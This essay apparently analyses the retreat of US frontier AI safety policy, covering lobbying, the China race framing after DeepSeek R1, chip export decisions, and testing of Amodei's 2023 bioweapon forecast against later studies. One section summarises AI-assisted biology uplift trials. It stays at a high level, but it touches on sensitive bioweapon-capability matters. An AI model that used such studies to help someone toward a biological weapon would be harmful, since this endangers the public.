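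Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, which makes it easy to mistake agreement for influence. The super PAC network Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte in his 2026 primary, but he had rejected licences for frontier AI more than a year before the network existed. The network explained its choice by praising "proven legislative champions", in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

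The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025, so its spending can't explain why Congress lost interest in 2024 or why Trump revoked Biden's order. It might explain some of what Congress failed to do afterwards. If a legislator drops a safety bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, the super PAC never has to spend the money, so its influence doesn't appear in the spending records. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future meant to frighten legislators in this way.

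The November results may have weakened that fear. Democrats won many races after attacking technology companies, and Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now worry more about voters than about pro-AI money. But Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that frontier rules would still need 60 votes in the Senate. The group's allies therefore need only 41 senators to block them.

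### What research finds about lobbying

Lobbying also seems to work best when the goal is to block a law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, tracked a random sample of 98 federal lobbying issues for four years and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy did not change on roughly six in ten issues. The side with more money won little more often than chance would predict.

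Rich organisations often lobbied against other rich organisations, or alongside poor ones, so the better-funded side had less of an advantage than its budget suggested. Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude from this that money is useless. Existing policy already reflected earlier victories by powerful groups, and anyone who wanted to change it had to get past committees, both chambers and the president, while its defenders could block the change at any of those points.

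The theory that blocking a new law is easier than passing one helps to explain why AI companies did well in Congress in 2024 and badly in 2025. In 2024 no law imposed duties on frontier developers, so opponents of licences only needed Congress to do nothing. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws needed Congress to act in 2025, and they lost in the Senate despite record AI lobbying and White House support. The theory fits the revocation of Biden's order less closely, because a president can change an executive policy alone.

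In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the people attending were donors. Karam Kang, in a 2016 study of energy legislation, estimated that lobbying had very little effect on whether a policy passed, but that the policies were worth so much to companies that lobbying still paid off. An AI company could therefore rationally spend millions on a rule it had little chance of changing.

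All of these methods may miss influence over which proposals legislators consider. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way AI companies gained influence, 13 named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and 10 named influence over academic research.

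Seventeen experts' impressions can't measure how often companies succeeded, and the interviews took place before Trump returned to office. But agenda-setting explains what happened with Obernolte and Lieu better than vote-buying does, because the reasons both men gave concerned subjects on which IBM, Meta and their allies had been supplying arguments. If the argument about losing to China persuaded legislators, companies gained far more from it than their reported lobbying fees suggest.

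## Before and after DeepSeek: the China explanation

The warning that strict rules would hand AI leadership to China became much more vivid after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in text before it answers. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning. DeepSeek needed little data labelled by people because it relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount of o1's. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone copy, modify or sell the model.

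Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow down Chinese AI. R1 suggested that the restrictions had not kept China far behind, and Seddiq reports in *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* that it raised doubts about whether they worked. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost less than $6 million. Many people mistook this for the cost of building R1, but it left out earlier research and experiments.

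On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion. Marc Andreessen, quoted by Kraus, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump called it a "wake up call", as Thierer reminded a House hearing that April.

### What the alarm came too late to cause

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had been promising to revoke it since December 2023, so his decision did not depend on R1.

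Trump signed his own order on AI three days after R1's release and four days before Nvidia's shares fell. Specialists were already discussing R1 by then, and officials could have read about V3 in December. But the order's text mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article attacking the idea that America must deregulate to win, Gilad Abiri goes further than the order's wording by treating its call for "global AI dominance" as explicitly about outpacing China.

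| Date | Event | Could alarm about R1 have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order | No |
| 2024 | Opponents of a California safety bill warn about China | No |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme | No |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's order | No |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a review of Biden's AI policies | Very unlikely |
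| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall | Yes |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris | Yes |
| May 2025 | Senate holds "Winning the AI Race" hearing; House passes the state-law moratorium | Yes |

David Sacks nevertheless used R1 to defend the revocation. He said the model showed that Trump "was right to rescind" an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks may well have believed this, but Trump had already made the decision and given other reasons for it.

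### The rivalry before R1

Ted Cruz warned about Chinese AI more than eight years before R1. At a Senate hearing in 2016, he said that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and others could have grave implications for national security, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). In 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

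By 2023 members of Congress were making the same argument about the new AI models. At one House hearing, a subcommittee chairman warned that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI "for evil" if it won the competition. Soon after Biden signed his order, a speaker at another House hearing said that suppressing AI innovation at home would not stop China from advancing. Andreessen Horowitz then funded a website against SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to require safety testing of powerful models. According to Transformer, the site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

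In November 2024, two months before R1, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, made the most ambitious proposal. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AI that could "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", in the words Kraus quotes. It also wanted the government to offer AI companies long-term contracts and funding. Such a programme would involve Washington much more deeply in frontier AI, so someone could take the Chinese threat very seriously without wanting the government to leave developers alone.

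Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior advisers "came back to China". Those advisers restricted chip exports and required frontier developers to report on their models. Fear of China was strong even while the administration was expanding frontier safety policy, so it can't have been enough by itself to cause the retreat. That fear could still have mattered once people who thought rules slowed companies down took over the White House.

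### Speeches and hearings after R1

R1 could have influenced what politicians said from February 2025 onwards. At a hearing on energy early that year, several Republican representatives claimed America was falling behind China because it had too little power for data centres, according to Mintz's *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers* (2025). In April Obernolte chaired a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". In June John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee on China, said "we are in a new Cold War" with AI at its centre, The Independent reported.

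Sam Altman's two Senate appearances show the change in tone most clearly. In May 2023 he endorsed licences for some AI models. In May 2025, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that he barely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. In R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, Adam Thierer compared the two hearings and concluded that the race with China was "now the dominant congressional concern" about AI.

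The comparison makes R1 look more influential than it probably was. A Judiciary subcommittee under Democratic control held the first hearing, while the Commerce Committee held the second under Cruz, who would likely have raised China even without DeepSeek. OpenAI had also lobbied against a safety provision in 2024, so its position was changing before R1.

Hearing titles are a poor guide for the same reason, since what a committee discusses depends partly on its job. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Their titles covered rules, journalism, election deepfakes and company insiders, but not China. The House Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property, however, held a hearing titled *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023), with AI in its subtitle.

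Other evidence also suggests that Congress was losing interest in a new AI regulator long before R1. The industry group Chamber of Progress used an AI model to sort the topics in 28 hearings from 2023. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), its summary, reports that members moved from discussing a new federal agency at the start of the year to discussing specific harms in particular sectors by the end. The group preferred lighter regulation and had a reason to advertise this result, but the timing matches what Obernolte and Lieu said the following spring.

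Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members of Congress mentioned China or an AI race before and after R1. A useful count would follow the same members on the same committees, since new chairmen could change the total even if no member's views had changed. Even then, it would be hard to separate DeepSeek's effect from the new president's, because R1 was released on the day Trump was inaugurated.

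Members who talked about a race still talked about safety. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that at Moolenaar's June hearing, members of both parties insisted that America must lead but also asked how to balance speed against safety. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought the hearing had revealed a second race, of "humanity against time", because any country that built superintelligence could lose control of it.

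R1 probably helped the campaign for preemption most directly. A trade group's leader called the proposed moratorium on state laws "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it warned against letting China "get the upper hand", according to Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's account, in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. (Transformer's main funder is the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has also funded safety work.)

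But the case for preemption predates R1. Thierer had proposed a "learning period" without new AI regulation in 2024. And even after R1, the Senate rejected preemption. Five months after the Sputnik comparisons, senators who agreed that America had to beat China voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium.

### Chip sales as a test of motive

Politicians can mention China because they fear it or because doing so helps sell a policy they already want. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal could succeed if its backers linked it to China. To tell the two motives apart, we need to look at a decision in which holding China back would cost American companies money, such as whether to allow chip exports.

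Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within Biden's limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it there, which stopped the sales and suggested real fear of China. But the administration reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. The Commerce Department changed its rules the following month to permit such sales case by case. Because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, the decisions to permit sales are better evidence of American motives than the number of chips sold.

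The administration also loosened controls on chip sales to other countries. At the May 2025 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported keeping chips out of China but opposed Biden's caps on sales to most other countries, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025), a lobbying firm. Within days, the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule that set those caps.

Sacks defended the chip sales against the charge of insincerity. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push China into making its own. On this view, America wins when most of the world depends on its technology. Stephan Lang, a former diplomat, told Roll Call that officials genuinely disagreed about whether to stop China from developing the technology or make China depend on American products. Trump also kept Nvidia's newest chips off the Chinese market,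 so he had not abandoned controls altogether.

Still, dependence doesn't explain why the government took a share of the revenue. The payments are easier to explain if Trump also saw chips as a source of money and leverage. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". As an opponent, Meeks had an interest in describing the policy this way, but Nvidia's payments give his description some support.

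Some Republicans in Congress passed this test much more clearly than the White House. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the same committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* says would require Congress to review licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. Six months later he was still arguing that America could extend its lead by denying China such chips, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Mast was willing to cost American companies sales in order to hold China back, so he probably did fear its progress and wasn't just using it to argue for deregulation.

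Other administration decisions were hard to reconcile with a single-minded effort to beat China. In TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, criticised cuts to federal agencies and feared deeper ones at the National Science Foundation and at NIST, which housed the government's frontier testing. During the Pentagon's later contract dispute with Anthropic, Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, said that "killing Claude doesn't help us beat China". These decisions show that competing with China often gave way to other goals, but different officials made them for different reasons, and some in the administration may still have feared China.

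The administration also drew the same conclusion from different estimates of how close the race was. In early 2025 Sacks said R1 had shown that the race was close, so America couldn't risk keeping Biden's rules. In September 2026 Trump said America led by about a year and still favoured light regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. A country might want to protect a large lead as well as a small one, but if no estimate of the gap would change the policy, the gap probably doesn't determine it.

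Fear of foreign access to American AI could also lead to much stricter control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the race narrative encourages government both to help companies stay ahead and to "review and license American AI development".

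### Would lighter rules help America compete?

Competition with China could be a good reason for what Trump did even if it doesn't explain well why he did it. Losing even an ordinary competition over a technology with military uses can seriously harm a country, whether or not its rival plans to build superintelligence. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), says that the story of such a Chinese plan is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But Xi Jinping told China's leadership in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology", and he wanted the country to master advanced chips.

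American regulators also have no authority over Chinese developers. If they delay an American model because it has a dangerous capability, a Chinese company may release one with the same capability, perhaps with weights that anyone can download. In the R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China’s DeepSeek to U.S. national security*, Thierer says that America is "not going to bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with export controls. He would rather help American companies move quickly, as Congress did in the 1990s. His *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* credits the success of America's internet companies to policies under which computing and the internet were largely "born free".

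OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek released R1. If the government had needed three months to approve o1, OpenAI would have lost most of that lead. This is a strong argument against slow licensing but a much weaker one against Biden's reporting duty, because a developer could send the government its test results and keep working without waiting for an answer.

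Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts that AI raises national security problems. But he argues that giving up regulation to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", makes sense only if three assumptions hold: deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and moving faster without safeguards improves security overall. He thinks all three are wrong.

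Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He sees no sense in giving up lasting protection for such a brief advantage. A supporter of lighter rules could answer that each month of delay matters more when the lead is narrow. The disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters. It could be decisive if the first country to build AGI would gain permanent dominance. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Officials who agreed with him had much less reason to sacrifice safety for a short lead.

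Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and findings about pollution limits may not apply to testing AI models. China is a closer comparison. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that for four years China had the world's "most extensive and burdensome" AI regulations, including vetting models before release, and that it largely caught up with America over the same period. Chinese companies might have caught up even faster without those rules. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before release, apparently because it worried about the burden, but it kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

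Abiri disputes the third assumption by arguing that the dangers grow with time. Weaker oversight would first make cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation easier, then help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually encourage companies to release AGI they couldn't control. American rules can't remove these dangers if Chinese developers create the same capabilities, but they can apply to the companies that create them first. Trump himself estimated in September 2026 that those companies were American and about a year ahead.

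## Forecasts against outcomes: harms that did not appear on schedule

Anyone weighing safety rules against a lead over China has to judge how soon the dangers will come. In 2023 prominent scientists and executives told Congress that some of these dangers were only a few years away. By the end of 2024 there had been no known biological attack carried out with AI's help, a presidential election had passed without AI visibly deciding the result, and members of Congress were asking for proof of danger. But the date given in the most important dated warning had not yet arrived.

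### What the Senate heard in July 2023

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that Anthropic had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge not found in textbooks or on Google, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would be able to supply the rest, giving many more people the technical ability to mount a large attack.

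Amodei was forecasting what AI would be able to do by some point between July 2025 and July 2026. He did not predict that anyone would carry out an attack.

Amodei's reasoning started from three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year, or 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Such growth is a good reason to expect much stronger models, but it can't be used to work out how strong a model must be to teach someone to grow a virus. Senators had to rely on Anthropic's study for that, and Amodei described it only in outline, offering more detail in private.

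Amodei's condition about guardrails soon dropped out, and a risk lasting until mid-2026 became a danger expected in 2025. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he left the condition out of his shorter spoken statement. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, had already told the hearing that witnesses expected two years "before we see some of the biological, most severe dangers". The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's fear that this could happen "in as little as two years". Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

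The other two witnesses were vaguer about dates. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, thought AI might reach human-level intelligence "within a few years or decades" and worried most that it might take only five years. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said many researchers thought artificial general intelligence was approaching, but he gave no date. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development nor the statement on extinction risk that Amodei and Bengio signed gave a date for disaster.

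| Statement | Kind | When due | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: without guardrails, AI may supply every missing step of a biological attack | Dated and conditional | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly borne out on screen; unproven in laboratories |
| Amodei: AI may bring "extraordinary insights" across many sciences | Dated | July 2025 to July 2026 | Too vague to score |
| All three witnesses: AI deception threatens the next election | Warning with a natural deadline | November 2024 | Deception occurred; no measured effect on the result |
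| Bengio: human-level AI, perhaps in five years | Loosely dated | July 2028 for the five-year version | Not yet due |
| Russell: AI may escape human control | Undated | Never | Nobody can score it |
| Blumenthal: witnesses expect severe biological dangers in two years | Attributed by someone else | July 2025 | No known attack |

Amodei's forecast about science can't be tested by its date alone. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design working viruses that kill bacteria. That is impressive, but Amodei never said how many such results would make him right. These statements also come mostly from one hearing, so they can't show how accurate the warnings of 2023 were overall.

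### Deception in the 2024 election

Blumenthal asked each witness about immediate threats to the 2024 election. Amodei named propaganda and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Bengio feared that people could cheaply adapt a published model to behave like an online troll. Russell was most concerned about disinformation tailored to individuals, which he thought an attacker could produce for a million people "before lunch". None of them predicted that AI would change the result.

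Some people did use AI to deceive voters. In January 2024, calls imitating Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Later that year Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that Wired magazine had compiled. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the people who did use AI to deceive could have made similar material cheaply without it.

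In November 2024 Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported that it had found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. It lacked the data to rule out an effect, and it thought fake content had inflamed political arguments.

Both studies are better evidence about viral deepfakes than about Russell's fear. Wired could collect only examples that someone had noticed and made public, which would seldom happen to a message written for a single voter. Still, a legislator who had expected AI to overwhelm the election could reasonably conclude in December 2024 that it had not.

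### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

The first careful tests of biological risk came out in January 2024, six months after the hearing. RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI gave biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, differences too small to be conclusive.

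*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that such studies found limited evidence of substantial help beyond what the internet already offered. But the studies tested the models of 2023, which Amodei had called incomplete and unreliable, so the results are consistent with his forecast for 2025 and 2026.

The largest laboratory trial took place just as his forecast window opened. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right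 materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant could complete three tasks that resemble steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). In a separate survey, subject specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively.

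Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could finish a task unaided, about 14% would finish it with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

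Bad advice was part of the problem. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, also found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' chats, according to Homeland Security Newswire. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because a better model can correct a wrong DNA sequence more easily than it can make up for a user's poor lab technique.

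AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises another 2026 study, which gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Even so, novices got only part of what the models could offer. On a test of practical virology problems, the Hindustan Times reports, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

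Even good advice may not be enough to complete a weapon, because an attacker must get many steps right in sequence (Olvera, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*). With seven steps and an even chance of succeeding at each, the chance of finishing is below 1%. If AI made one step certain, the chance would rise only to about 1.6%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a group with money and trained people would start with better odds, but the calculation shows how AI could help with planning and still leave most novices far from a weapon.

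Developers nevertheless became more worried. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) recounts OpenAI's warning that the ability to reason about biological data could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. A company can sensibly take precautions when it cannot rule out a danger, though this is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the danger exists.

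Some later assessments were less alarming. The AI company Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither its new model, Beam, nor a rival, Kimi K3, gave novices material help. Its test asked a small number of people to write a plan for reconstructing a virus and involved no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, so the evidence does not fully support its conclusion. According to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, still thought in September 2026 that chatbots had a relatively limited effect on biological risk.

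Amodei's forecast was partly right about the information models would be able to provide. Britain's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. But no published trial has shown novices using AI to complete all the steps. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, eleven months before the forecast window closed, and novices might have done better with newer models.

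### What the absence of an attack can tell us

Safeguards may have prevented some harm. Amodei's forecast applied to a world without adequate guardrails, and companies spent the following three years adding them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. Safeguards can't explain the laboratory result, though, because Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

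If companies' safeguards work, a legislator might also conclude that no law is needed. Amodei had anticipated this in 2023, arguing that responsible developers could protect their own models, but someone else might build a model from scratch, steal one, or adapt one whose weights were public.

Most people also do not want to commit mass murder. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, said the first question about terrorism should be "why there is so little of it". The few people with the motive rarely have the expertise and resources. AI could help some of them considerably for years before anyone attempted an attack, so a year without one is weak evidence that the danger is small.

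A forecast of risk is not wrong just because the feared event does not happen. If by "substantial risk" Amodei meant one chance in four, there was a three-in-four chance that AI would still have gaps in mid-2026, and he would still have been right to warn senators. But he gave no number, so it is hard to show that his forecast was wrong and hard for a senator to use it. He later said of malicious people with an easy way to kill millions that "sooner or later one of them will do it", but he set no deadline, so the passage of time cannot prove that warning wrong.

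The best argument for acting anyway is that preparation takes time. Amodei told the senators to make policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years. Blumenthal did not want Congress to delay and disregard the dangers, as it had with social media. If Congress had waited for an attack before creating a testing agency, the agency would have had to hire experts and design tests during an emergency.

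Rules against future dangers are politically difficult because the burden comes before the benefit. As Leicht argues, companies notice new paperwork immediately, while such a rule is unlikely to make anyone's life tangibly better in the near term. If the rule works, voters may never see what it prevented.

### The House asks for demonstrable risk

The clearest sign that missing evidence mattered in Congress is the report that the House task force under Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu published on 17 December 2024. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) quotes its advice that Congress should not place undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". In May 2024, Lieu had asked for a named threat or harm. The report gave this advice while discussing whether to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it may not apply to all frontier policy.

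Supporters of lighter regulation read the House AI Task Force report as favoring the approach they wanted. Adam Thierer told the Lawfare podcast that a preference for seeing "how these things play out" over writing rules in advance had "very much informed" the report. From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech* credited the defeat of California's SB 1047, whose critics had complained about a lack of evidence, with turning Congress away from "speculative AI risks". By contrast, NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* described bipartisan support for regulating the most dangerous uses of AI.

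The Center for AI Policy, which advocates binding rules, praised the task force in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024). But it complained that the task force's report neglected catastrophic risk, using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote.

"Demonstrable" can mean that a harm has already happened or that a test has shown it could happen. The first meaning would require Congress to wait for victims, while a good laboratory trial could satisfy the second. The Trump administration used the word in the second sense in June 2025, when it told CAISI to examine demonstrable risks and listed biosecurity among them, although no known biological attack had involved AI.

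People can ask for evidence without opposing safety policy. In July 2024 NTIA, a telecommunications agency within Biden's Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended first that the government collect more evidence. Two months later another part of the department proposed requiring developers to report their safety tests, which would have helped the government collect it. Legislators who demanded proof of danger but opposed a reporting requirement would have had to depend on what companies chose to share.

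### Failed forecasts and the impression of failure

The mood had changed by the time Trump was preparing to take office. *Vibe shifts*, an article in Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, said that many of the "most breathless predictions" had not come true. It called biological risk more hypothetical than real, noted that deepfakes had not destroyed public information, and found AI agents too unreliable for most sophisticated misuse, though the incidents of 2026 made that last judgement outdated. It also contrasted Amodei's warning to Congress with his long, optimistic 2024 essay on AI's benefits.

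Of those predictions, only the election warnings had reached a clear deadline. The period covered by Amodei's forecast would not begin for at least another six months. Air Street Press recorded an impression that the warnings had failed, and that impression could reduce urgency whether or not it was fair. A senator who remembered "two years" from Blumenthal or a newspaper would have started to doubt the forecast earlier than one who had read the written testimony.

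According to Leicht, policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but in hurried meetings and press reports the frightening scenarios were easier to remember than the qualifications. He says some decision-makers came to believe that biological danger was more urgent than it was. When studies then found that current models offered limited help in causing biological harm, the advocates who had emphasised that danger lost credibility. Leicht's account is plausible, but he doesn't name the decision-makers, so it lacks a documented case.

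Air Street Press itself gives other reasons for the change: governments had already given safety advocates much of what they wanted, companies needed to make money, and Trump's likely return encouraged companies to present themselves as champions of American technology. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* attributes the change to the industry's promotion of a practical and prosperous vision of AI, which "drowned out" the warnings. On that account, the warnings would have faded even if they had included no dates.

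Failed forecasts are a weak explanation for Congress's loss of interest. Lieu asked for a specific example of harm ten months after Amodei testified and six months before the election, too early for either warning to have proved wrong. The RAND and OpenAI studies were available by then and could have influenced him, but nothing he told Politico shows that they did. He described a lack of proof, which doesn't require a forecast to have failed.

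The revocation of Biden's order fits this explanation less well. Trump promised it in December 2023, less than five months after the hearing and a month before either study appeared, and his complaint was about censorship. His administration also did not treat the biological warnings as discredited. In its Action Plan of July 2025, at the start of the period covered by Amodei's forecast, it warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new risks from biological weapons.

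## Testimony about reputation: effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board

Policymakers may have dismissed warnings about advanced AI because they stopped trusting the people who gave them, rather than because they found the evidence thin. Donors from effective altruism (EA) funded much of the work behind those warnings in Washington. The movement's reputation suffered when FTX collapsed in November 2022 and again when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman a year later. If safety policy lost support as a result, some officials with power over it should have trusted it less after learning of its links to EA, but hardly any have said they did.

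### From mosquito nets to AI

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded effective altruism (EA), according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Its early members favoured cheap, proven ways to save lives, such as handing out mosquito nets. Some then adopted longtermism, which puts preventing human extinction ahead of short-term causes. Suppose a grant reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, that is worth 8,000 lives if we count only the eight billion people alive today, and another million if we also count a trillion people who might live later. Critics reply that this reasoning can justify spending almost any sum on very unlikely dangers.

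Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Open Philanthropy became the largest of these donors. Information about the grants below comes from two Politico reports from late 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grants | Connection to AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million in 2016, then $11 million more | Led by Stuart Russell, a witness at the Senate hearing of July 2023 |
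| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 | Later called for licences |
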